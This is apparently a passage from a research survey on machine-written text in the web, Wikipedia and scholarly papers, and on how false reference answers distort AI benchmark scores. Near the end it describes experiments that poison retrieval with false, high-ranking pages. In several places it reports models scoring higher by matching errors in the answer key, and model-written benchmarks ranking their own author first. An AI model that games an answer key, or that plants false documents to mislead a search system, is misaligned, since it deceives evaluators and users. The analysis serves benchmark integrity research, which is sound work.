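The alternative to a detector is to track how often certain words appear. Models overuse some words, such as "delves" and "potential", so these words became more common in published text after 2022. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, turn the increase into an estimate. Let $q$ be the share of papers that contain a given word, $p_{\text{human}}$ the share that would contain it if nobody used a model, and $\beta$ the share of papers that a model helped to write. Then

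$$\beta \ge \frac{q - p_{\text{human}}}{1 - p_{\text{human}}}.$$

In December 2025, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these". The trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. So a model had written or edited at least (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 25%, of the abstracts.

This is the detector formula again, with one word as a crude detector. Its false-alarm rate is $p_{\text{human}}$. Its sensitivity is unknown, so Holzwarth and colleagues assume the highest possible value, 1, which gives a lower bound on the share. They then look for any of a large set of words instead of one. Nearly every text that a model has worked on contains at least one word from the set, so the sensitivity is close to 1 and the lower bound is close to the real share.

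The method needs no examples of machine-written text, but it can't identify which papers a model wrote or edited. It also assumes that human vocabulary would have continued on its earlier trend. Some people have probably picked up the style of chatbots, and others avoid words associated with it. Holzwarth and colleagues think these effects are small compared with direct editing by models, but the assumption becomes less reliable every year.

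### The web

The best estimate for the web comes from Visokay and colleagues, who sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots in the Common Crawl archive, dated January 2019 to August 2026. For each snapshot, they sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites with links from many important sites, and drew 20,000 sites in all. They took every site in the top tier, about 900, because a simple random sample would have included very few of them. They picked pages at random within each site and kept those with at least 500 characters of main text.

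A second detector, which works differently, also scored the English pages. A statistical model then estimated the true share of pages containing text that a language model had written or edited, together with the detectors' error rates, which were allowed to vary with language, length and type of site. The estimated share for August 2026 was about 24%.

| Pages, August 2026 | Share with text that a model wrote or edited |
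|---|---|
| All pages | about 24% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |

The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. These figures include pages that a person wrote and a model only edited, so the share of machine-written text must be lower.

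A benchmark builder can greatly reduce the share of machine-written text by using only government and university sites. Most of the difference between those sites and .com sites remains after Visokay and colleagues adjust for language, length and centrality. Using only well-connected sites helps less than one might hope, because the top tier includes Wix and WordPress.org as well as Harvard and the European Union. Answers to obscure questions also tend to be on less connected sites. The two outermost tiers contain 99% of all sites and may have the only page for many questions about a small town or a minor musician.

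Benchmarks that use live search don't draw pages at random. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 38.9% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in January 2026 and 42.7% of those it cited for the same questions in June. These rates aren't corrected for detector errors. With the example detector from above (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.98), a 42.7% flag rate would mean a true share of about 46%, because at high shares the missed texts outnumber the false alarms. If the false-alarm rate were as high as it is on mixed-language pages, the true share would be far lower. Even so, a checker that relies on live search probably meets a higher share of machine-written text than the web-wide 24%.

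News sites vary widely in how much machine-written text they publish. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. A detector found signs of model use in roughly 9% of the articles, mostly in small local papers. A rule that accepts any newspaper as a source would treat these small papers the same as the rest.

### New Wikipedia articles and all Wikipedia text

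Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) made one of the first estimates for Wikipedia in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. They adjusted two detectors so that each flagged 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The detectors then flagged over 5% of newly created English articles. If a detector catches 70% to 90% of machine-written articles and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, a flag rate of 5% implies a true share of about 4.5% to 5.8%. The flagged articles tended to be low quality, and many were self-promotional or took one side of a controversy.

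A later estimate, made with Pangram, put the machine-written share of new articles and drafts at about 20% in late 2025 and 15 to 16% in early 2026. Some of those drafts never became articles.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, got a much smaller number because they looked at whole categories of articles, old and new. They had GPT-4o-mini revise some of Wikipedia's best articles and noted which words became more or less common. They then looked for the same changes in copies of Wikipedia saved each January 1 from 2018 to 2025, after subtracting the trend from before ChatGPT. In some categories, the change was about as large as if the model had revised 1% of the text. The result depends a good deal on which words go into the calculation. (Huang and colleagues also tested how such text affects translation benchmarks and retrieval.)

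Estimates of the machine-written share can be high for new articles and low for all articles, and both can be right, since new articles are a small part of the encyclopedia. Suppose an encyclopedia with 7 million articles gains 200,000 in a year, and a fifth of those are machine-written. Those 40,000 articles make up less than 0.6% of the new total. The share among all articles then keeps rising even if the share among new ones levels off. Something similar seems to be happening on the web. According to Graphite figures that Visokay and colleagues cite, the machine-written share of newly published English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026, while the share among all pages kept rising.

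The number a benchmark builder needs depends on how the benchmark picks its questions. If it draws on all of Wikipedia, the machine-written share of all text is the better guide. If it asks about recent events, or about people who got their first article last year, the share among new articles is closer. Neither number covers everything, because people also paste model output into old articles. Some of Wiki Education's students were flagged for text that was already in the article they were editing.

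Estimates for languages other than English are poor. Brooks and colleagues found lower flag rates in German, French and Italian than in English, but detectors also tend to be worse outside English. The open version of Pangram caught only 36.3% of the machine-written texts in a multilingual test. There seems to be no comparable estimate for Wikipedia's small-language editions. Visokay and colleagues had no test texts for the languages of more than half the non-English web pages they sampled, so a low flag rate in a small edition would be weak evidence that it holds little machine-written text.

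### What Wikipedia's editors have done about it

On March 20, 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia accepted a new guideline stating that "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited" (quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) gives the two exceptions, which let editors use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing and to translate articles from another language. A translated article repeats the claims of the original, so two language editions that agree may count as only one source.

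Another rule lets administrators quickly delete machine-written articles that meet certain criteria, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports. But when Wiki Education proposed deleting some articles because a model had made up their content, other editors cancelled several of the proposals.

Wiki Education's programme, which brings in about 19% of new active editors on the English Wikipedia, suggests that early warnings work. The share of its students' work flagged by the detector Pangram peaked in spring 2025. That autumn, the organisation began emailing students as soon as Pangram flagged something they had added, and the share fell to just above 10%. Most of the remaining flags are on drafts and exercises rather than published articles.

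A reference source that bans machine-written text can still cite machine-written sources. The French news outlet Next keeps a list of French-language news sites that its journalists judge to be mostly machine-generated. Truong (2026), in *IA et faux médias*, reports that the list grew from 1,000 sites in January 2025 to nearly 20,000 in November 2026. Over 30,000 references and footnotes on Wikipedia lead to 2,187 of these sites, according to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026).

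The journalists judge the sites by eye, but Wikipedia's volunteers found no false positives when they checked an earlier list of just over 800 sites cited in the encyclopedia. This isn't an outside evaluation, since Next and the association Wikimédia France announced their partnership in a joint article, but the volunteers had good reason to object if the list had included proper newspapers.

A detector run on Wikipedia's text would miss this problem, because a person may have written the sentence in good faith from what looked like a local news report. If a model invented the report and nobody checked it, the sentence is still reference contamination. The volunteers are spending December 2026 trying to clean up 31 of the sites in 31 days, which would leave more than 2,100.

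### Scholarly papers

Estimates for scientific papers vary widely. Holzwarth and colleagues applied the word method to nearly 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers and estimate that 89% of those from December 2025 show signs of writing or editing by a model. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 2.7% of 7,251 medical articles published since the start of 2022.

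Part of the gap exists because the 2.7% includes papers from before ChatGPT, but more of it probably comes from what each method counts. The word method counts a paper if a model polished a single paragraph. The detector missed a lot of light use, flagging only six of the 15 articles whose authors disclosed using a model for writing. The mix of papers matters too. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 28% for papers from the UK in 2025 and 85% for those from South Korea, which fits with many authors using models to correct their English.

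Holzwarth and colleagues compared passages of equal length and found signs of model use in 68% of Discussion sections but only 32% of Methods sections. The false statement about bixonimania in *Cureus* was also in the discussion. It is therefore safer for a benchmark to take its answers from what a study measured than from what the study said about other people's work.

Polishing a paragraph does little harm to a fact, but an invented citation shows that nobody checked the output. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, went through 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, looking for cited titles that don't exist. They worked in stages:

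1. They searched for each title in two large databases of scholarly work and matched 95.1% of the references.
2. They used a model to remove references to things other than scholarly works and to clean up garbled titles, which left 1.54% unmatched.
3. They searched for the rest on Google Scholar.
4. They compared the share still unmatched with the share from before late 2022, and counted only the excess as invented.

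The last step serves the same purpose as running a detector on old text. Some real works are always missing from the databases, and the older papers show how many to expect.

By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv (preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing), 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 1.91% on SSRN (mainly social science and law) and 0.27% in PubMed Central (published biomedical papers). Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented citations in these four collections in 2025. Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented citations among many real ones, so removing the obviously bad papers wouldn't solve the problem.

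Screening catches few invented citations. About 79% of those in papers submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. When Zhao and colleagues compared bioRxiv preprints with their published journal versions, 85% of the invented citations remained.

In its third step, the audit counted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. This is a sensible way to handle old books that no database lists, but it means the audit misses an invented citation once circular reporting has spread it to enough papers.

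Other counts are much lower. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a Lancet study by Topaz and colleagues, who found an invented reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Papers in the PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly one invented citation for every seven papers, more than ten times what Topaz and colleagues found. They verified only references with a standard identifier, which many invented ones presumably lack, and they counted individual fakes, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess. The Lancet figure is best read as a minimum, but both studies show a steep rise in invented references.

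Invented references also appear in computational linguistics, which produces many factuality benchmarks. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counted 20 papers with such references at the field's main conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025, or 2.59% of that year's papers.

### How much of the machine-written text is wrong

These shares are not error rates, since machine-written text can be true. A benchmark builder would most like to know what fraction of a reference source's machine-written statements are false.

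Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, comes closest to an estimate. The organisation ran the detector Pangram on all 3,078 articles that people in its programmes had created since 2022, and it flagged 178. About half of the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles against their sources. They expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds cited real sources on the right subject that did not contain the claims attributed to them. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed the check.

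Pangram seems to raise few false alarms on this kind of text. It flagged none of the student work from before ChatGPT, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). Pangram gives Wiki Education free access, and Pangram's chief executive was on the panel where a staff member reported this result, but the test on old text is hard to get wrong.

Two-thirds of 178 is about 119 articles, or 3.9% of all the new ones. This may be the closest anyone has come to measuring reference contamination rather than just machine-written text, because a claim missing from its cited source probably came from the model. The figure is not an error rate, because a claim that fails the check may be true or false, as Wiki Education points out. Wiki Education's chief technology officer, Sage Ross, says that current models often get the facts right but fail when they have to tie a specific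 claim to a specific source.

If the same pattern holds in scientific papers, the invented citations counted there are a small part of the problem. Many more citations would lead to a real paper that doesn't support the claim, and an audit of titles can't find them.

New editors also misread sources, and Wiki Education did not check a comparable set of unflagged articles, so nobody knows how many human-written ones would have failed. A proper study would take flagged and unflagged articles of the same age on similar subjects and have checkers trace each claim to primary sources without knowing which articles the detector had flagged. No such study seems to exist for Wikipedia or any other major reference source, so anyone estimating the error rate of a benchmark's answer key from the share of machine-written text has to assume how often that text is false.

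## Calculating what wrong references do to a score

A benchmark builder who can only guess how many reference answers are false can still calculate how much a given number would distort scores. The distortion depends on the fraction of reference answers that are false and on which models repeat the false answers.

### A formula for the distortion

Take a benchmark with a key error rate of $e$. Call an item sound if its reference answer is true, and let $a$ be the share of sound items that a model gets right. On the other items, let $m$ be the chance that the model gives the same false answer as the key, and $t$ the chance that it gives the true one. The two needn't add up to 1, because the model can also give a different false answer or none. Then

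$$\text{observed score} = (1-e)a + em, \qquad \text{true accuracy} = (1-e)a + et.$$

The sound items cancel when we subtract one from the other:

$$\text{observed score} - \text{true accuracy} = e(m - t).$$

So the score is too low if the model tends to answer correctly where the key is wrong, and too high if it tends to repeat the key's mistakes. A misprint like 1878 for the lighthouse gives an $m$ near zero, so models that give the right date lose points. If the models learned 1878 from the same page the key's writer used, $m$ may be close to 1.

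A perfectly truthful model has $a = 1$, $t = 1$ and $m = 0$, so it scores $1 - e$. With a key error rate of 5%, that is 95%. A model can score above 95% only by matching false answers in the key, so once the best models get near 95%, a higher score is a bad sign.

False keys can also put two models in the wrong order. In this example $e$ is 5%:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on sound items | 90% | 88% |
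| Gives the true answer when the key is false ($t$) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Gives the key's false answer ($m$) | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Observed score | 85.6% | 87.9% |
| True accuracy | 89.5% | 84.1% |

Model A loses 3.9 points because the answer key marks some of its correct answers wrong, and Model B gains about as many because some of its wrong answers match errors in the key. Model B therefore scores about two points higher, although Model A's actual accuracy is more than five points higher.

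In the worst case, one model always repeats the false reference answers and gains $e$, while the other always gives the true answers and loses $e$. Wrong references could therefore account for any lead smaller than $2e$. For SimpleQA, which has an estimated error rate of 3%, that is any lead under six points. Real pairs of models will rarely differ this much in $m$ and $t$, so the error will usually be smaller than $2e$.

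### What happens when someone corrects the key

Correcting a key changes a model's score by $e(t - m)$. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) uses this change to test for memorised answers. A model that had memorised the wrong labels should do worse on the corrected items because it would keep giving the old answers.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues applied such a correction to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), they had experts repair flawed questions and answers, then compared seven models' scores on the old and new versions. On the repaired items, a model's old score is roughly $m$ and its new score roughly $t$. GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%, so $m - t$ was about −0.38. Its score on the whole text-only benchmark rose by just under 10 points, which implies that the repaired items made up about 26% of it. All seven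 models gained at least 29 points on these items, so none of them owed its old score mainly to repeating the old key. (Some of the gain comes from clearer questions, because the experts also reworded some of them.)

A small change in score after a correction doesn't show that the errors were harmless. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) gives an example from image recognition, where the reference is a label for what a picture contains. In one comparison, correcting the labels raised the best model's score only from 64.3% to 65.3%. But 13% of its original successes became errors, because the model had named things that weren't in the picture, and 26% of its original errors became successes. The model lost about eight percentage points and gained about nine, and the formula shows only the difference.

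### Estimating the key error rate from exposure

If a share $x$ of a benchmark's items rest on machine-written text, and a share $f$ of the claims in that text are false, contamination adds about $xf$ to the answer key's error rate. If $x$ is 15% and $f$ is 4%, that is 0.6 percentage points. Both figures are assumptions. Researchers have measured the amount of machine-written text in several sources, but $f$ is largely unknown. If $f$ were 20% instead, contamination would add three points.

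Ordinary human error is often larger than 0.6 points. To estimate it for SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. After excluding mistakes by the automatic grader and the annotator, they found real problems with 2.8% of the items. Not all of these problems were false keys. One question, about the showing of John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce at the Pacific National Exhibition, had two correct answers because the car was there in both 2014 and 2015. But the check could not detect an error that all three annotators took from the same web page.

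Fact-checking benchmarks seem worse. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 items from 14 of them and found 6.7% mislabelled and another 9.1% ambiguous. They warn against applying these rates to the full datasets because they filtered the items first.

Under these assumptions, the contamination rate is a fifth of SimpleQA's human error rate, but contamination could still change a ranking more. Suppose 3% of the keys contain misprints that no model repeats, and two models each know the true answer 80% of the time. Each loses 2.4 points, and the gap between them stays the same. Now suppose 0.6% of the keys contain claims that an earlier model made up, and the two models behave like Models A and B above. Model A loses about half a point and Model B gains about as much, which changes the gap by 0.9 points. Human errors can have the same effect if models have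 learned them, as they might have learned the Casio watch's wrong release year.

The estimate $xf$ also assumes that builders choose items without regard to how models do on them. Many keep only questions that some models fail. If 0.6% of the candidate questions have false keys, the screening models fail all of those, and they fail 30% of the sound ones, then the false share among the questions that remain is

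$$\frac{0.006}{0.006 + 0.994 \times 0.30} \approx 2\%.$$

Such a screen removes false answers that the screening models share, because those questions look easy, and keeps the false keys that those models didn't match. In FACTS Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers, so every false key that got into the test was an answer it had given. The five screening models had an $m$ of zero on those keys in that trial. Gemini might not repeat its false answers from memory, but if it did, the screen would have selected errors that raise its score relative to the other five.

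### Do errors in the key affect all models alike?

Some benchmark builders accept an answer key written by a model, arguing that they only want to compare models. Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* for a set of 57,750 engineering questions whose answers GPT-5 Mini wrote. They tested seven models on about a tenth of the set. Three judge models compared each response with the reference answer and scored it from 1 to 5. GPT-5 had the highest mean score, 4.48, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 with 4.30.

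According to Naser and colleagues, "systematic errors in reference answers affect all models equally" and so leave the ranking intact. For two models A and B, the formula gives

$$\text{observed lead} = \text{true lead} + e\left[(m_A - t_A) - (m_B - t_B)\right].$$

Errors therefore affect all models equally only if $m - t$ is the same for all of them. That would be true if every model repeated every false answer, but a new model that gave the correct answers instead would then lose points relative to the others.

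The ranking of the models can stay the same under weaker conditions. Suppose that errors fall on items at random, no model repeats them, and each model gives the true answer on those items as often as on sound ones. Then every score is $1 - e$ times the true accuracy. Better models lose more points but stay ahead. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) describes 1,000 simulations in which researchers flipped a safety benchmark's labels at random. The rankings stayed close to the original, with average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98, where 1 means the same order. The paper adds that this does not rule out systematic bias, which is the relevant concern when a model wrote the key.

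Corrections of real benchmarks have given mixed results:

- **Medical questions.** *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that removing 125 questions with doubtful keys raised all twelve models by two to three points. The order stayed the same, except that a tie between two DeepSeek models broke.
- **Humanity's Last Exam.** The seven models also kept their order after the corrections by Zhai and colleagues, apart from one broken tie. But the lead of Qwen3-Max over DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank from 5.1 points to 1.8.
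- **Fact-checking.** After Seo and colleagues corrected labels and removed ambiguous items, MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth among nine models. OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second.

How researchers look for errors affects these results. Seo and colleagues checked only items where at least one of four strong models disagreed with the label. That favours general-purpose models that resemble those four, although the researchers left the four out of the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out the medical audit, which covered every question that all twelve models missed but only 60 of those that all twelve were marked as getting right. Any false answer shared by the label and every model would be in that second group.

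An audit can introduce its own bias. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but only those on which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt. Removing the flawed questions raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7% and widened its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 6 points to 14. Much of the rise must be real, since the physicists found many bad questions. But the review could find only wrong answer keys that had lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's score, not ones that had raised it, so the wider lead is weak evidence about the two models' relative ability.

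There is also direct evidence that $m$ differs between models. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) studied benchmarks that ask which of several answers is best. They identified probable labelling errors by finding items where stronger models were less likely to agree with the key. One reward model, a type of model that scores answers so that developers can train other models, agreed with 78% of the suspect labels, while similar models agreed with 38%. With only two possible answers, $t$ is $1 - m$. If 5% of such a benchmark's labels were wrong, the first model would gain 2.8 points and the similar models would lose 1.2.

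Land and Bikel can't tell whether this model had seen the labels in training or whether its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark. On factual multiple-choice questions, reward models showed no unusual agreement with wrong answer keys. So this is evidence that $m$ can vary a lot, but not that it usually does on factuality benchmarks.

A benchmark written by a model often favors that model. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models create translation tests and grade the results, and each model ranked itself first. Part of the advantage came from the style of the test texts rather than from false answers, so fact-checking would not have removed that part.

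### The ERI benchmark's check on its own key

Naser and colleagues also argue that the model that wrote the key, the models they tested and the judges "share no training pipeline". But OpenAI made the model that wrote the key (GPT-5 Mini), the top-ranked model (GPT-5) and one of the judges (GPT-4.1 Mini). If any of the seven models tends to make the same mistakes as the key, it is most likely GPT-5.

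They then try to measure how many reference answers are false. They reason that when a reference answer is false, strong models would answer correctly and the judges would give them low scores for disagreeing with the reference. The three strongest models scored 3 or below on only 1.7% of the items, which Naser and colleagues treat as an upper bound on the share of false reference answers.

This assumes that $m$ is close to zero for strong models, but whether strong models share the key's errors is exactly what the check needs to find out. If all three give the same false answer as the key, they get high scores, and the item counts as evidence that the key is sound. Suppose every one of the low-scoring items has a false key, and the check catches every false key except those that the strong models share. Then

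$$e = \frac{1.7\%}{1 - m},$$

where $m$ is the chance that they share a false answer. The key error rate would be 3.4% if $m$ were 0.5, and 11% if it were 0.85. The check also misses false keys when the judges are lenient, since a long, well-explained response may score 4 even if its final number differs from the reference. It can err in the other direction too, because some low scores must come from hard questions with sound keys. So 1.7% is not an upper bound.

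Still, shared false answers probably don't explain GPT-5's first place. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 is 0.17 points on the five-point scale. If 3% of the references were false, and agreeing with a false reference earned a response three points more than disagreeing, the largest possible advantage would be 0.09 points. To produce the whole lead, nearly 6% of the references would have to be false, even if GPT-5 always matched the false answers and Claude never did. The judges' preference for answers written like the reference, if they have one, could be a larger factor.

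Naser and colleagues give a narrow confidence interval for GPT-5's mean, from 4.470 to 4.496, but it covers only the uncertainty from sampling questions. Testing more questions would narrow the interval further without reducing the error from false keys.

### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers face this problem whenever they evaluate a new diagnostic test. They compare its results with a reference standard, such as a laboratory culture, which may itself be wrong.

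The usual reference test for typhoid fever is blood culture, which almost never finds typhoid in a person who doesn't have it but misses about half of those who do. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives a constructed example in which 20% of the patients have typhoid. A new test detects 80% of the true cases and correctly clears 90% of the other patients. If its errors are unrelated to those of the culture, its sensitivity still appears to be 80%, but its specificity appears to be only 82%. This is because the new test finds patients whom the culture missed, and the comparison counts them as false alarms, just as a benchmark marks a model's correct answer wrong when the reference answer is wrong.

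If the new test instead detects the same cases as the culture, perhaps because both need a lot of bacteria in the blood, its sensitivity appears to be 100% even though both tests miss one patient in five.

Both effects are well known. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that a reference commonly makes a classifier look worse than it is when their errors are unrelated, and better when their errors are strongly correlated. A study of tests for the gut infection campylobacter, *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, found that using culture as the reference standard understated the accuracy of all the newer tests.

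Incorporation bias is a more extreme case, in which the new test's result is part of the reference standard. For example, a panel of doctors might decide who has typhoid after seeing the new test's results, which then influence the diagnoses used to judge the test. To guard against this, a common checklist for diagnostic studies includes the question of whether the people who interpreted the reference standard did so without knowing the new test's result. SimpleQA's second annotator worked under a similar rule, but the FACTS Parametric annotators did not.

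### Why agreement can't replace a perfect standard

In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter published a way to estimate the accuracy of two tests without a perfect standard. Researchers apply both tests to two groups of subjects and count how often the tests agree and disagree. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the three assumptions: the disease is more common in one group than in the other, each test is equally accurate in both groups, and the tests' errors are independent once the subject's true state is known. Under the last assumption, the chance that both tests are positive is

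$$P(+,+) = Se_1 Se_2\,p + (1 - Sp_1)(1 - Sp_2)(1 - p),$$

where $Se$ and $Sp$ are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and $p$ is the share of subjects with the disease. There are similar equations for the other three combinations of results.

Each group provides three independent figures, since the four shares must add up to 1. Two groups provide six, which is just enough to solve for the six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two values of $p$.

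The products in the equation are correct only if the errors are independent. Suppose each test wrongly gives a positive result for 10% of healthy subjects. Both tests do so for 1% of healthy subjects if the errors are independent, but for 10% if the tests always err on the same subjects. To allow for any amount of overlap, researchers need at least two more unknowns, one for subjects with the disease and one for those without it, and six figures can't determine eight unknowns. More groups don't help, because each group is a different mixture of the same two unknown patterns of results.

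In the extreme case, two tests always make the same errors and so never disagree. The Hui–Walter equations then have a solution, consistent with the counts, in which both tests are perfect.

A benchmark builder could try the method with two models in place of the two tests. Each model would label claims as true or false, and the two groups would be claims about famous subjects and claims about obscure ones. The second assumption would fail, since models are less accurate on obscure subjects. The third would fail if both models had learned the same false claims from the same pages, and their agreement would make them look more accurate than they are.

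Other corrections have the same weakness. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compared several of them on simulated data, and all performed poorly when the new test's errors were related to the standard's.

Researchers can add terms for related errors if they have outside information about which tests are likely to fail together. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* added them for two antibody tests used on sheep and goats because both measure the same biological process, which was known from how the tests work rather than from how often they agreed. For a benchmark, the equivalent information is where each source got its claims and what each model was trained on.

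## Experiments that put model output into the references

Researchers have tested more directly how model output affects a benchmark by deliberately putting it into the reference for a translation test and scoring the same systems again. Others have put machine-written text into the sources that models read before they answer, which is a different experiment because the answer key stays correct.

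### Machine translations as the answer key

Flores is a translation benchmark made of Wikipedia sentences with reference translations in many languages. Huang and colleagues kept the English sentences, had GPT-4o-mini translate them into 11 other languages, and used the results in place of the original translations. They then scored translation systems against both sets of references, using BLEU among other measures. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on the short word sequences it shares with the reference.

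Most scores rose with GPT-4o-mini's translations as the references. In French, Facebook's NLLB went from 87.04 to 96.75 BLEU and overtook Helsinki-NLP, which went from 88.39 to 89.40. Neither system had changed, but GPT-4o-mini's French was closer in wording to NLLB's than the original translations had been. Google's T5, however, fell from 68.33 to 65.93.

The reversal does not appear under BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words in context and so penalizes paraphrase less. Helsinki-NLP led NLLB in French by 0.005 both before and after the swap. Both systems' BERTScores rose in all 11 languages, and their order changed only in Italian, where they had been tied.

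The BLEU figures also need some caution, though the direction of the changes is more trustworthy than their size. Scores near 90 are far above what translation systems usually get on Flores, and Huang and colleagues give two different results for T5 in German (a rise from 30.24 to 44.18 in the text, and from 71.52 to 80.09 in a table).

The experiment also measures wording rather than truth. A French reference might say that the Port Ellery lighthouse "a ouvert en 1887" or "est entré en service en 1887". Both are correct, but a system that uses the first phrase gets a better BLEU score against the first reference. Writing 1878 instead of 1887 lowers the score only slightly, because it changes one word. SimpleQA's grader would accept either phrase and give no credit for the wrong year. The Flores result is good evidence that a ranking can depend on who wrote the reference even if every reference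 is correct, but it doesn't show how often models repeat each other's false claims.

### News articles that a model rewrote

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues used articles from 2020 to 2024 on Wikinews, a sister site of Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each wrote more than 1,800 multiple-choice questions about the original articles. Both models also rewrote the articles, told only to revise them. Three models then answered the questions from memory, with the full article, or with three passages that a search program picked.

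The table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the questions that GPT-4o-mini wrote, averaged over the five years. Without any article it got 74.9% right.

| Version of the articles | Full article | Three passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.9% | 86.6% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Rewritten by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 88.0% | 81.7% |

Gemini's versions probably did worse because they left out details. When the newer Gemini 3 rewrote the articles, accuracy on the full articles recovered to 93.2%. One original article dated the International Space Station's release of a pallet of old batteries to March 11, 2021. The rewritten article gave only "March 2021", and the model reading it chose March 8.

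The answer key came from the original articles, so these figures measure only the damage to what the models could look up. The same loss of detail would also matter if a benchmark used the rewritten articles as its reference. Under FActScore's rule for claims that the reference doesn't address, a model would lose a point for giving the exact date of the battery release but not for writing "March 2021". A benchmark can therefore penalise precise answers even when its rewritten reference contains no false statements.

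### Search results filled with machine-written pages

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated a search engine whose pages gradually become machine-written. They work for the search company Naver. The experiment had four steps:

1. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with answers that people had checked, and downloaded ten Google results for each.
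2. GPT-5-nano wrote 20 new pages per question. The researchers added one per round, so after 20 rounds two-thirds of the pages were machine-written.
3. A ranking program chose the ten best pages for each question. They tried both BM25, an old formula based on matching keywords, and a language model.
4. GPT-5-nano answered the question from those ten pages, and GPT-5-mini compared the answer with the one in MS MARCO.

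They did this once with well-made pages and once with deliberately false ones. For the well-made pages, GPT-5-nano combined several of the original Google results into a new article and included keywords from those results. For the false pages, it wrote clickbait without seeing the original results, then replaced names and numbers with plausible but wrong ones.

| Pages added | Ranking program | Added pages in the final top ten | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after 20 rounds |
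|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-made | BM25 | 81% | 68.2% | 67.7% |
| Well-made | Language model | 80% | 68.4% | 70.2% |
| False | BM25 | 19% | 68.2% | 65.6% |
| False | Language model | 0.1% | 68.4% | 67.9% |

When the well-made pages were half of the available pages, they already filled 68% of the top ten results under BM25 and 76% under the language model. Accuracy hardly changed, which isn't surprising, because the judge model rated 67% of the well-made pages correct, compared with 52% of the Google results.

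Yu and colleagues describe this as a collapse in source diversity. They infer the collapse from the share of machine-written pages and don't measure diversity separately. The inference is reasonable because all 20 new pages about a question derive from the same ten originals, so they add no independent source.

The false pages had much less success. They made up as much as 24% of BM25's top ten at the halfway point, but the language model ranked almost none of them that high. Even with BM25, they made up no more than 0.5% of the pages cited in the answers. Accuracy with BM25 fell by 2.6 points, and some of that may be chance. With the language model as ranker, accuracy in the fifth round was 1.8 points below its starting value, although only 0.02% of the pages in the top ten were false.

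The false pages differed from the well-made ones in style as well as in truth, so the ranking programs may have rejected them for being clickbait or lacking the right keywords rather than for being false. A competent article with one invented date is a more likely form of reference contamination, and it would probably rank about as well as any other competent article. False pages that do rank highly can make models much less accurate. *VerTox* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added false documents, built to rank well, to a search over Wikipedia. The accuracy of two models on 100 questions peaked at 0.70 with the original documents and stayed near 0.30 with the false ones.

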